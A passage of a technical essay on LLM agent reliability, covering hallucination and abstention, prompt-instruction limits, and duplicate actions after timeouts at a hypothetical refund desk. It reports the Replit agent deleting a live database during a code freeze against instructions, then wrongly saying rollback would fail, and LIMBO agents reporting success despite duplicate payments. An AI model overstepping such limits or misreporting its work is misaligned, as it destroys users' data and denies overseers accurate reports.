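Developers can build systems that don't meet the calibration assumption. Kalai and colleagues reject the general claim that hallucination is inevitable and limit it to base models. Their counterexample is a system with a question-and-answer database and a calculator. It answers the questions it has stored, works out well-formed calculations and otherwise replies "I don't know". This contradicts Xu and colleagues less than it appears to, because the external aids they exempt include databases and calculators.

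At the refund desk, code fetches the order and puts it in the context, so the model has less need to recall rare facts. But models can still make mistakes about information in their context. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, spelled the word out and got it right.

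### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

One proposal is to state in each question how many points a wrong answer loses. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining to answer earns 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 above 90%.

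Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to abstain on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it abstained. The percentages of wrong answers below follow from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty:

| | Correct | Wrong | Correct, with abstaining | Wrong, with abstaining |
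|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

With the method, every model made fewer errors but also scored lower on plain accuracy, so a developer seeking a high leaderboard rank would reject it. The remaining errors would still be far too many for unattended payments. The method also relies on variation between answers, which a deterministic server removes, so repeated answers would agree even when they are wrong.

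Even with the penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer written in the prompt, all four models scored below zero without the double check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Researchers disagree about how well models can detect the limits of their knowledge. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that models have no mechanism for distinguishing gaps in their knowledge from inherent ambiguity in a question. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is correct. The SimpleQA results at least partly support the more optimistic view, because abstaining removed many more wrong answers than correct ones.

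Abstaining can also make a model look more reliable than its answers are. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models invented the names of software packages when writing code. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names among the packages it mentioned, at 5.02%, but the lowest share of responses with an invented name, at 2.15%, mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that narrowing the range of outputs doesn't always help either, by constructing collections of formal languages for which a generator can't get below a chosen error rate, however narrow its range.

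### Failure rates in aviation and process control

The more harm a failure does, the rarer it has to be. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US Federal Aviation Administration target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For process control, which includes the emergency shutdown of chemical plants, they cite SIL 4, the strictest level in an international safety standard, and give its limit as a dangerous failure probability of 1 in 100,000. For systems that rarely have to act, SIL 4 actually covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

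The rule of three shows what it would take to support such claims by testing alone:

| Claim | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| At most 1 wrong refund in 100 | 300 requests |
| At most 1 wrong refund in 10,000 | 30,000 requests |
| At most 1 dangerous failure in 100,000 demands | 300,000 demands |
| At most 1 catastrophic error in a billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours |

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so nobody could establish the aviation figure by flying one aircraft. Safety engineers also rely on the design. Rabanser and colleagues mention requirements that flight software be deterministic, and models of thousands of ways a nuclear reactor could fail. Engineers can also combine parts that fail independently. Two such parts that each fail once in 100,000 demands would fail together once in 10 billion. Pan and colleagues report that agents built on the same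 model tend to fail together, so this calculation doesn't apply to two copies of a language model.

A refund desk can be less reliable than an aircraft because most of its mistakes are cheap and reversible. In Rabanser and colleagues' analysis of τ-bench, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation for every model, while severe violations were rare. The shop could accept a statistical bound of 1% on wrong refunds for $40 kettles. It would want a much stronger guarantee against paying $40,000 on the same order, and the cap in the payment code already provides that without 30,000 test runs.

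## How far instructions in a prompt can be relied on

The shop could also put its refund cap in the prompt, with a line such as "Never refund more than the customer paid." This takes a minute, needs no programming and works most of the time. Unlike the check in the payment code, though, it makes a larger refund less likely rather than impossible.

### Influence and enforcement

A model receives an instruction as tokens, like everything else in its context. The instruction changes the logits, and with them the probabilities of the possible outputs. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so an instruction can make an output very unlikely but can't rule it out.

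Suppose a coding agent reaches a point where it has a 2% chance of issuing a command to delete the database. The developer adds "never delete the database" to the prompt, which lowers the command's logit by 5 (treating the command as a single token). The odds shrink by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and the probability falls to about 1 in 7,300. If the agent reaches this point 10,000 times, it still has about a 75% chance of deleting the database at least once. Greedy decoding would never pick the command here, but it would always pick it in contexts where the command has the highest logit despite the instruction, and nobody can list those contexts in advance.

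The developer could instead connect the agent to the database through an account that lacks permission to delete. The database then rejects any delete command the agent sends. This structural guarantee holds as long as the account's permissions are correct and the agent can't get access to another account.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests. It advises against relying on them wherever a developer could enforce the same rule with a hard mechanism.

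The refund desk's prompt contains both the shop's policy and the customer's message, and the model receives both as tokens in the same context. The customer's message can therefore shift the same output probabilities as the shop's policy. Developers mark the source of each piece of text and train models to give some sources priority over others. This priority is a learned tendency, so it also makes some outputs more likely without ruling out the others.

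Researchers disagree about how much control prompts give. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions, the standing instructions that a provider or developer sets for a model. Some papers report that stating values explicitly reduced unsafe outputs. Others found that models followed familiar values, such as helpfulness, more reliably than values the user had defined. A US executive order and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both treat these instructions as something to govern. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control", because regulating the text does not guarantee the model's behaviour. Similarly, an auditor at the shop can learn from the prompt what its author intended, but not what the desk does.

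### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent did this despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, and during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

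When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty query results. That reply is generated text and doesn't establish why the agent deleted the data. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually. Much of this account comes from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

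The freeze had evidently left the agent with access to the live database. Replit's main remedy was to remove that access. It began automatically separating development databases from production databases "to prevent this categorically", as Masad put it in the announcement quoted by NDTV. The company also improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. If the separation is complete, an agent working on the development side can still wreck the development database, but it cannot access the live one.

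### Many rules in one prompt

A real system prompt often contains dozens of rules. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, measured how many a model can follow at once by asking five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Every prompt had the same five structural rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs and a set closing sentence. The rest named words to include or avoid. Code checked each rule, and each model wrote 160 essays for each number of rules. The table gives the share of essays that satisfied every rule:

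| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

At 80 rules, only 4 of the 800 essays were free of violations. At 120 and 160 rules, none were.

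A model can score zero even if it follows most of the rules. If it follows each of 80 rules 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it follows all of them with probability 0.97⁸⁰, or about 9%. To follow all 80 nine times out of ten, it would have to follow each one about 99.87% of the time.

The decline was steeper than multiplication alone would produce. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of essays. If each further ten rules had been equally easy to follow, it would have followed all 20 in 88% of essays, all 40 in 77% and all 80 in 60%. Its actual results were far lower, even though the added rules were easier on average than the first ten. So the model must have followed individual rules less reliably as the list grew, or the rules must have interfered with each other.

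An earlier experiment by Harada and colleagues (2025) shows both effects. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o followed a single instruction 94% of the time, but when given ten, it followed each one only 85% of the time. It followed all ten in 21% of responses, close to the 20% expected if errors were independent (0.85¹⁰). When a model rather than code judged the responses, 66% appeared to follow all ten, so a team that relies on such a judge could miss most of the failures.

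Eliav also varied how the rules were presented and found no layout that helped every model. Markdown headings and bullets gave no reliable advantage over plain text. At 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

### Conflicts and sheer number

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, looked for instructions that interfere with each other. They took 22 instructions that code can check, such as "at most 50 words" or "output valid JSON" (a structured data format), and combined them at random into prompts of 1 to 20 instructions. They measured the follow rate, the share of instructions that a response satisfies. This is more lenient than Eliav's measure, which counts only responses that satisfy every instruction.

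When given one instruction, all three models tested followed it about 96% of the time. When given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. GPT-5-mini followed about four instructions on average whether it was given five or 20.

Anand and Chattaraj then tested all 231 pairs of instructions. Fifteen pairs are impossible to follow together, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". Of the other 216, about 12% failed together much more often than their separate failure rates would predict. For example, Sonnet always wrote exactly five bullets when given only that instruction, and always included a section on assumptions when given only that one. When given both instructions, it never followed both, although it could have put some of the five bullets in that section.

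The instruction to use JSON was involved in more conflicts than any other. In one response to eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON, which made it break four of the others, including one to add a "Summary:" line at the end. The output did not indicate that any instruction had been broken.

Anand and Chattaraj attribute the decline to interference between instructions, but their figures suggest that interference is only part of the cause. Dropping four instructions (JSON, all-lowercase text, a code block around the response, and the 50-word limit) resolves all fifteen impossible pairs, so those pairs alone would still allow a follow rate of at least 80% with 20 instructions. GPT-5-mini had the lowest follow rate but the fewest conflicting pairs (36, compared to 41 for Sonnet and 48 for Gemini). For this model, Anand and Chattaraj themselves blame the accumulation of instructions.

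Kutomanov's experiment supports this explanation because its rules can't conflict. Each rule is an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless list of words, and no rule affects the words that another covers. The experiment scored 642,430 replacements by GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. Each doubling of the number of rules cut the odds of a correct replacement by about a third. The model also followed rules late in the list of rules less reliably than early ones.

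From these effects, Kutomanov calculates an "instruction capacity", the number of rules a prompt can contain before the fitted model predicts a success rate below a chosen target. For a target of 95% correct replacements, the capacity is about 37 or 38 rules for a short text with few replacements, and 18 or 19 when every word needs replacing. These numbers come from one old model and an artificial task, so they don't show how many rules a current model can handle at a refund desk. In a third of the requests, the model also lost its place in the text. This depended on the length of the text and the density of replacements, not on the number of rules.

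Prompts usually gain instructions as developers maintain them. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) describes how a developer who sees a bad output adds an instruction to prevent it from recurring. The new instruction may not work, and it may make the model less likely to follow the existing ones.

### One rule over a long session

A model can often fail to follow even a single rule if it has to apply the rule many times. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) gave a coding agent the trivial rule of starting every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". The rule was in a configuration file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comment in roughly 60% to 68% of functions with the file, and in none of 524 functions without it.

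McMillan found no detectable effect from the length of such a file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the rule or a contradictory instruction in a second file, although developers commonly assume that layout matters. The task mattered much more. The agent followed the rule in 84% of functions when it built a button and in 45% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function, though not steadily. McMillan noticed this pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

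In Eliav's test, every rule applied to one short essay, but a longer file doesn't necessarily add rules that constrain the same piece of output. This difference may explain why the finding about file length seems to contradict the experiments with many rules.

A model's recent actions can also affect whether it follows a rule. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, that was allowed to share some data with a cloud service but had to withhold the rest. In one run, the model answered two questions about room numbers and then refused to send a restricted email address. In another run with the same rule and request, it correctly sent two permitted email addresses and then sent the restricted one too. Testing each request in a fresh conversation would not reveal this failure.

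### The wording of an instruction

Two instructions with the same meaning can have different effects. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) gave models ten paraphrases of an instruction for ranking search results. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, scored between 0.20 and 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. Larger models in the same family scored higher and varied less.

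Stronger models still have this problem. Kutomanov describes a test by Dong and colleagues that gives a model credit for a task only if it succeeds on every variant, including paraphrases and versions with distracting additions. GPT-5 was the most robust model tested, but its score still dropped by 18.3%.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no such sensitivity. It gave four models dilemmas about what to deal with first, reworded 262 of the prompts, and detected no reliable change in how often the models prioritized a particular subject. This test compares averages over the whole set, so changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

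The difference in wording can also be one of firmness. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, audited 17,930 conversation turns from a trial in which GPT-4o guided young adults through reflections on their careers. The trial ran twice, with a different system prompt each time:

| Behaviour | First prompt | Result | Second prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies of at most two sentences | Avoid long responses | 24% of replies | Keep to one or two sentences | 72% of replies |
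| Praise or reassurance | Do not overdo it | 84% of replies | Do not validate automatically | 52% of replies |
| Challenging the user's plans | No instruction | 1.1% of replies | Ask gently challenging questions | 1.2% of replies |

The firmer wording coincided with much less praise, but it may not have caused the whole drop, because the first trial used students and the second a national online sample. With the firmer wording, about half of the replies still contained praise, counting brief openers such as "Great". The request for gentle challenges made no visible difference. The human coders agreed least about challenges, but challenges were so rare that this hardly affects the conclusion.

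Nepal and colleagues conclude that the agent followed only rules that are easy to check, and they advise developers to write such rules. But the agent often broke checkable rules too. The first prompt told it to ask one question at a time, and 39% of its replies asked several. It kept to the two-sentence limit in 82% of replies early in a session, but in only 62% after the fifteenth turn. Countable rules are still useful because the developer can see when the agent breaks them, whereas nobody noticed until the audit that the agent almost never challenged anyone.

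### What prompts do achieve

Prompts can still change behaviour a great deal, though they don't prevent every violation. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes where an agent could make tool calls that a policy forbids. Without the policy in its prompt, the model had no information about the rules, and it made forbidden calls in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy, it did so in 14.8% of episodes in one set of tasks and 13.2% in another.

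To follow a rule, a model also needs the facts that determine whether the rule applies. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) added an organisation's general rules to the prompt but left out information about the people and records involved. The violation rate in risky cases fell from 95.3% to 40.7%. Better wording could not have prevented all the remaining violations, because a model can't reliably withhold a confidential file if nothing in its input indicates that the file is confidential.

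Developers can recover some of the compliance lost with long lists of instructions by having a model rewrite the lists. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list once, grouping the instructions by type, merging those that overlapped and stating which should take priority in a conflict. With 8 to 20 instructions, this raised the follow rate by 11 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini. Sonnet's rate fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. With 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini still failed to follow about two thirds of them. The comparison used random lists, so a prompt that a person had already edited carefully might gain less.

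Elder and colleagues revise the response instead of the prompt. In their most effective practical method, a model writes five revised versions of its response, a second model call judges how many instructions each version satisfies, and the harness keeps the one that satisfies the most. For Llama-3.3-70B with ten instructions, this raised the follow rate from 66% to 70%. When code checked the instructions exactly, the rate rose to 75%, so the model judge's errors lost more than half of the possible gain. With the model judge, the largest improvement for any model was 7 points, with two instructions.

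Repeating the instructions can also help. Kutomanov cites a test in which users added requirements over a long conversation. When the researchers repeated all the requirements at the end, the share that models fulfilled rose by 22 points, which suggests that the models had trouble finding the requirements among the earlier messages.

Stronger models generally lose less as instructions accumulate, but the differences between them depend on the task. When giving advice under 20 instructions, GPT-5-mini had a follow rate of 20%, compared with 60% for Sonnet 4.6. When writing code, the two were almost level at 44% and 45%. Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model McMillan tested, followed the comment rule in 82% of the functions it wrote, but it ran in a newer version of the software with extra reasoning turned on, so the improvement may not come from the model alone.

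Whether this is good enough depends on how often a rule comes into play and how serious a violation is. Suppose 1 in 100 requests to the refund desk could lead the model to break a certain rule, and it does so in 14% of those cases. With 10,000 requests a month, the shop gets about 14 violations. If the rule is to offer a voucher before a refund, the shop can tolerate that and leave the rule in the prompt. If the rule is the cap on refunds, 14 violations could be expensive, and a few lines of code would prevent them.

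Some rules can't be written as code. The shop can't define "polite" or "damaged" exactly, so it has to explain them to the model in words and measure how often the results are acceptable. The experiments with many rules suggest giving each call only the explanations it needs. For example, the shop can leave the rules for writing emails out of the call that judges the damage, and most of the refund policy out of the call that writes the email.

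## Why a step cannot simply be repeated

Suppose the refund desk correctly decides to return $40 for the cracked kettle in order 4417, and the harness sends the request to the payment service. The call times out after thirty seconds without a reply. The customer may receive $80 if the harness sends the request again, or nothing if it doesn't. The cap on refunds doesn't prevent a double refund, because each request is for no more than the customer paid.

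### What a timeout leaves open

When a payment request times out, the caller knows only that no reply arrived in time, and can't tell which of three cases applies. The request may have got lost before it reached the service, so the service never paid. The service may have paid, but its reply got lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the service will pay in a minute or an hour.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, a test of how models decide whether to retry, work out where each choice leads. Applied to the refund, their analysis gives the following number of payments:

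| Choice after the timeout | Request lost | Request still in the queue | Already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the same idempotency key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do not send again | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An idempotency key is a label that the caller attaches to a request so that the service carries out the request at most once. Reusing the key is the only way to pay the customer exactly once in every case.

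### The classical remedies

Programmers faced this problem long before language models, and they have several ways of dealing with it.

An idempotency key is a label, such as "refund-4417", that the caller makes up and sends with the request. The service stores the label with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored outcome instead of paying again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reports that Stripe, a payments company, returns the original charge when a key is repeated with the same parameters, and an error when the parameters differ.

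The caller can also check whether the refund exists before paying again. This requires up-to-date records, but many services show new records only after a delay, so a refund can exist for two minutes before it appears in a search.

Another option is to undo the duplicate afterward with a compensating action, such as charging the customer $40. Some actions cannot be undone. An apology, for example, does not remove a duplicate email from the customer's inbox. Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it, because a customer who gets a refund for a double charge still paid twice in the meantime. Several research systems, including SagaLLM and Atomix, build compensation into the harness. AgentRewind, by contrast, restores an agent's own context and files but treats its calls to outside services as irreversible.

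Finally, the harness can save the result of each completed step in a durable log. After a crash, it reads the log, skips the steps that have results and continues with the next one. *Rules of Workflows*, by the cloud company Cloudflare, explains how this works in the company's own product. The software finds each saved result by the step's name. If a developer puts the current time in the name, the name is different after a restart, so the software finds no saved result and runs the step again.

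A log can't always show whether a payment went through. If the harness crashes after the payment but before the log records it, the restarted harness finds no result and runs the step again. Cloudflare warns that any step may run several times and advises developers to make steps idempotent. In its example, before charging a customer, the step checks with the payment service whether they have already paid.

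### When a model writes the call again

When an ordinary program retries a request, it sends the same request again. An agent often has the model rewrite the request, and the second version may differ from the first. The first might be for $40 and the second for $38, because the model deducted a fee. If the model is writing an email, the wording will almost certainly change.

A key that depends on the content of a request can fail to identify a repeat if the model rewords the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a key made by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a time period. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a small change to the text gives a different code. The paper's harness reuses the key when it resends a call itself. But if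 the model writes a new email to replace one that timed out, the new text produces a different key, so the mail server can't use the key to detect the repeat. An identical call made in the next time period also gets a different key.

A key based on the purpose of the request is more stable. Pan and Hou (2026) propose in *Agent-First Tool APIs* that each tool's description list the fields for its key. For the refund tool, these could be the order number and the type of action, which stay the same however the model words its reason. The fields still need to be chosen carefully. If the order contained two kettles and the other one breaks a week later, the key "refund-4417" would block a refund that the customer is owed. A key based on the complaint number would allow it.

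Under rules like Stripe's, the service would reject the $38 request because it reuses the key from the $40 request. This prevents a double payment but leaves the harness with an error. The harness can avoid this by logging the model's first request before sending it and resending the logged request after a timeout, so that the model can't change it.

### Why reading back cannot guarantee exactly-once

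Li proves that checking whether the refund exists, and paying only if it doesn't, is not a complete solution when the service accepts no keys and there is no known limit on how long a request can stay in the queue. The proof compares a lost request, which the service will never act on, with a request that the service will act on an hour after the timeout.

1. In both situations, the desk sees a timeout, and every check during the next hour shows no refund.
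2. Suppose the desk follows a rule that always gets the customer paid within ten minutes if the request got lost. Only a second request can achieve this, so the rule must send one within ten minutes.
3. If the request is in the queue, the desk has seen exactly the same things during those ten minutes. The same rule therefore sends a second request here too.
4. The service carries out the second request and, after an hour, the original. The customer receives two refunds.

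Waiting a day instead of ten minutes before resending the request doesn't help, because the original could take two days. Deciding at random whether to resend doesn't help either. If the rule is to resend with probability q, the customer goes unpaid with probability 1 − q when the original request was lost, and is paid twice with probability q when it was only late.

The argument fails if the service guarantees that it will act on a request within some time Δ or not at all. The desk can then wait for Δ plus λ, the time new records take to appear, and check once. Li notes that few services document such a limit. The desk can also ask a person who can see the queue, which the ordinary check does not show. Cloudflare's example has neither safeguard, so if the step runs again while the first charge is still in the queue, it will find no charge and make another.

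Li also proves that a reused key is sufficient. The harness keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. The customer gets at most one refund because every copy of the request carries that key, including a copy in the queue and any copy the network delivers twice. The customer gets at least one because the harness doesn't stop until the service confirms it.

This proof has its own conditions. The first request must carry the key, since a key added later can't protect a request already sent without one. The service must remember the key for as long as copies of the request might arrive. In the situations that Liu and colleagues simulate, it remembers the key for 24 hours. The connection must also eventually work again, or the harness will never receive its acknowledgement.

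### The LIMBO experiments

To find out how often real models duplicate actions, Li built LIMBO, a simulated company with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carried out tasks such as charging several customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance department. The simulator interfered with chosen calls in one of twelve ways. A call might time out before or after the service acted, take effect late, or return a plain error message such as "retry later". Code then compared a complete record of what happened with what the task required. Li graded 25,930 runs with nine models from five companies.

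The table shows how often a run contained a duplicate. The first group has six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and the second has two weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini and MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Li left the ninth model, GPT-4.1, out of the combined figures because it completed only part of the tests.

| What happened | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
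| Service acted, reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Service acted but reported a failure | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| Request was still in flight | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models handled a lost reply very well because they nearly always checked before trying again. They also retried when needed. When the service had not acted, agents completed the task in 99% of runs and created duplicates in only 0.6%.

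The same habit failed when the original request had not yet taken effect, as expected from the proof. The agent checked, found nothing and resent the request, and then the original took effect too. In 123 runs, the agent waited at least a minute before resending, and every one still ended with a duplicate. Nearly all of these runs involved services that show new records late. An email in LIMBO, for example, could leave 90 seconds after the agent sent the request and take another 120 seconds to appear in the Sent folder, or 210 seconds in total. An agent that waited 120 seconds after the timeout checked too early, because the timeout came within the first 90 seconds.

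Frontier models differed most on these late requests. GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them and Grok 4.7 duplicated 72%. In one run Li describes, GPT-6 Astra asked a human operator about the uncertain post instead of publishing it again.

Agents duplicated 28% of the actions they could check in an up-to-date list and 31% of those they could check only in a delayed one, but just 13% of those they could not check at all. The rate was lowest for these because frontier models usually asked the operator when no check was available. When a check was available, they relied on it, even though it could not show a request in flight. The simulated operator knew the true state of every failed request and always told the truth, so a real support desk might not do as well.

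The simulator caused these faults on purpose, so the rates apply only to runs in which something went wrong. They can't be used to estimate how many of the refund desk's ordinary payments will go out twice. The 74% also depends little on the model. All eight models had almost the same rate, because an agent gets no warning when the network delivers its request twice. The second effect is prevented only if the request has a key or the action is harmless to repeat, which was true for about a quarter of the affected actions. A company whose services all accept keys would have a much lower rate.

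Li also calculated each factor's share of the explained variation in duplicates. Where a check could reveal what had happened, the choice of model accounted for 53%. For requests that were late or delivered twice, the service's rules, such as whether it accepts keys, accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. The harness made almost no difference. GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI differ widely, but they produced duplicates about as often as a minimal harness running the same models.

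### Waiting compared with keys

The proof allows waiting to work if the delay has a known limit, so Li tested it. A layer of code held back each repeated request for a fixed time after the original and then checked whether the original had taken effect. In one version of the test, late requests always took effect after 90 seconds. In the other, they took between 40 seconds and two hours. The table gives the share of runs in which every intended action happened exactly once, along with the average simulated time per run:

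| Method | Delay of 90 seconds | Delay of 40 seconds to 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No added method | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Every service accepts keys | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |

Waiting did better than offering keys when the delay was short and known, but when the delay was unpredictable, an hour of waiting did worse than keys and took about 55 times as long. The exact percentages depend on the range of delays Li chose, but if the delay has no limit, some requests will take longer than any fixed wait.

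In LIMBO's normal set-up, only two of the eleven kinds of action that need a key accept one. Li changed the services so that all eleven accepted keys, and told the agents this in the tool descriptions. Agents attached keys in 98% of runs, and the duplicate rate across the tested faults fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

Every remaining duplicate came from a missing or changed key. Agents retried a late request with its original key in 432 cases, and none produced a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first request had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two cases, the model created a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates. Li suggests that the harness choose one key for each intended action and replace whatever key the model supplies. The guarantee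 would no longer depend on the model using the key correctly.

### Advice to the model and code around it

A developer who can't change the payment service might try changing the prompt. Li added five sentences to the system prompt, telling agents that a timeout doesn't mean failure and that they should check before repeating an action and reuse keys. The share of runs with every action done exactly once rose from 59% to 67% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and from 74% to 77% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It stayed at 77% for Claude Opus 5.5 and fell from 79% to 78% for GPT-6 Sol.

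Stronger models had little to gain because they already followed most of this advice. The original instructions also included a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed it, the duplicate rate for faults that a check can resolve rose from 29% to 51% for weaker models and from 4% to 7% for frontier models. The rate for double deliveries barely changed, from 74% to 75%.

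Code in the harness can make matters worse, because many programming libraries automatically resend a request that times out. When Li turned this behaviour on, the share of fully correct runs fell from 72% to 50%. The library sent the duplicate before the model had any indication of a problem.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose a safer layer of code, which checks the state of the service before every retry. They tested it on two tasks with Gemini Flash-Lite, using 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level. In one task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message:

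| Faults | Duplicates with plain retries | Duplicates with the checking layer |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 20% | 0% |
| Moderate | 44% | 16% |
| Many | 72% | 20% |

The improvement is large partly because the comparison was weak. The researchers told the agent with plain retries to resend failed calls without checking and to omit idempotency keys. When Li tested the same idea on models that were free to check, the share of fully correct runs rose from 59% to 62% for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and did not improve for any of the three stronger models.

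Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also tried a version that checks but never retries. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the version that checks and then retries and 58% for plain retries. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from checking, and that each retry is another chance for a duplicate or a new fault.

Li's own protective layer attached keys wherever the service accepted them, checked again after the documented delay, and blocked repeats that it could not verify. This raised MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%. But the layer also told the model that it would check before any retry, which made GPT-6 Sol ask the operator for help less often. Retries were no safer, because the layer's check could not detect requests in flight any better than the model's own check. GPT-6 Sol's duplicate rate for late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

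No such layer can prevent every duplicate. Even a version that Li gave perfect knowledge of all requests, including those in flight, reached only 87%. Nearly all its remaining duplicates were double deliveries to services without keys, which nothing on the caller's side can stop.

The shop also cannot rely on the agent to report the problem. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with at least one duplicate, the agent ended by reporting that it had completed the task, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. Some of these agents had no reason for doubt, because a request that the network delivers twice returns an ordinary success message. A manager who reads only the final reports would miss most double refunds, but the payment service's records would show them.

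### A single decision to retry

LIMBO scores a whole run by its results, so an agent can get credit for a reckless retry if the original request was lost. Liu and colleagues judge the decision to retry, whatever its outcome. They consider a retry justified only if it reuses a valid key, or if there is proof that the original request has ended without any effect and can't take effect later.

In one experiment, a call had timed out and a check had found nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna was told that resending with the original key was safe, but the prompt also included a second key that did not belong to the request. When the second key was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna used the original key in 39 of 40 decisions. When it was labelled "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the original key in only 10 of 40, retried with the wrong key in 11, and left the matter unresolved in 19. With three other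 labels like the first, Luna used the original key in 113 of 120 decisions, and with three others like the second, in 27 of 120.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, chose the correct key every time, so not every model has this weakness. The label also suggests a use for the wrong key, so it is misleading as well as worded differently. But an agent can easily come across another request's key in a log, which is another reason for the harness to manage keys.

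In another experiment, no key was available and the prompt did not say how reliable the check was. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 also responded to the order of the options, choosing to retry 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" came first in the list of possible actions.

An agent that makes a cautious choice at one point may still act less cautiously later in the run. In an additional test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol left the matter unresolved in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, a model with the same name duplicated 65% of late requests. The tasks and settings differed, and LIMBO's agents could make up to 40 tool calls, so an agent that held back at first had many later chances to resend.

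### Editing the same document again and again

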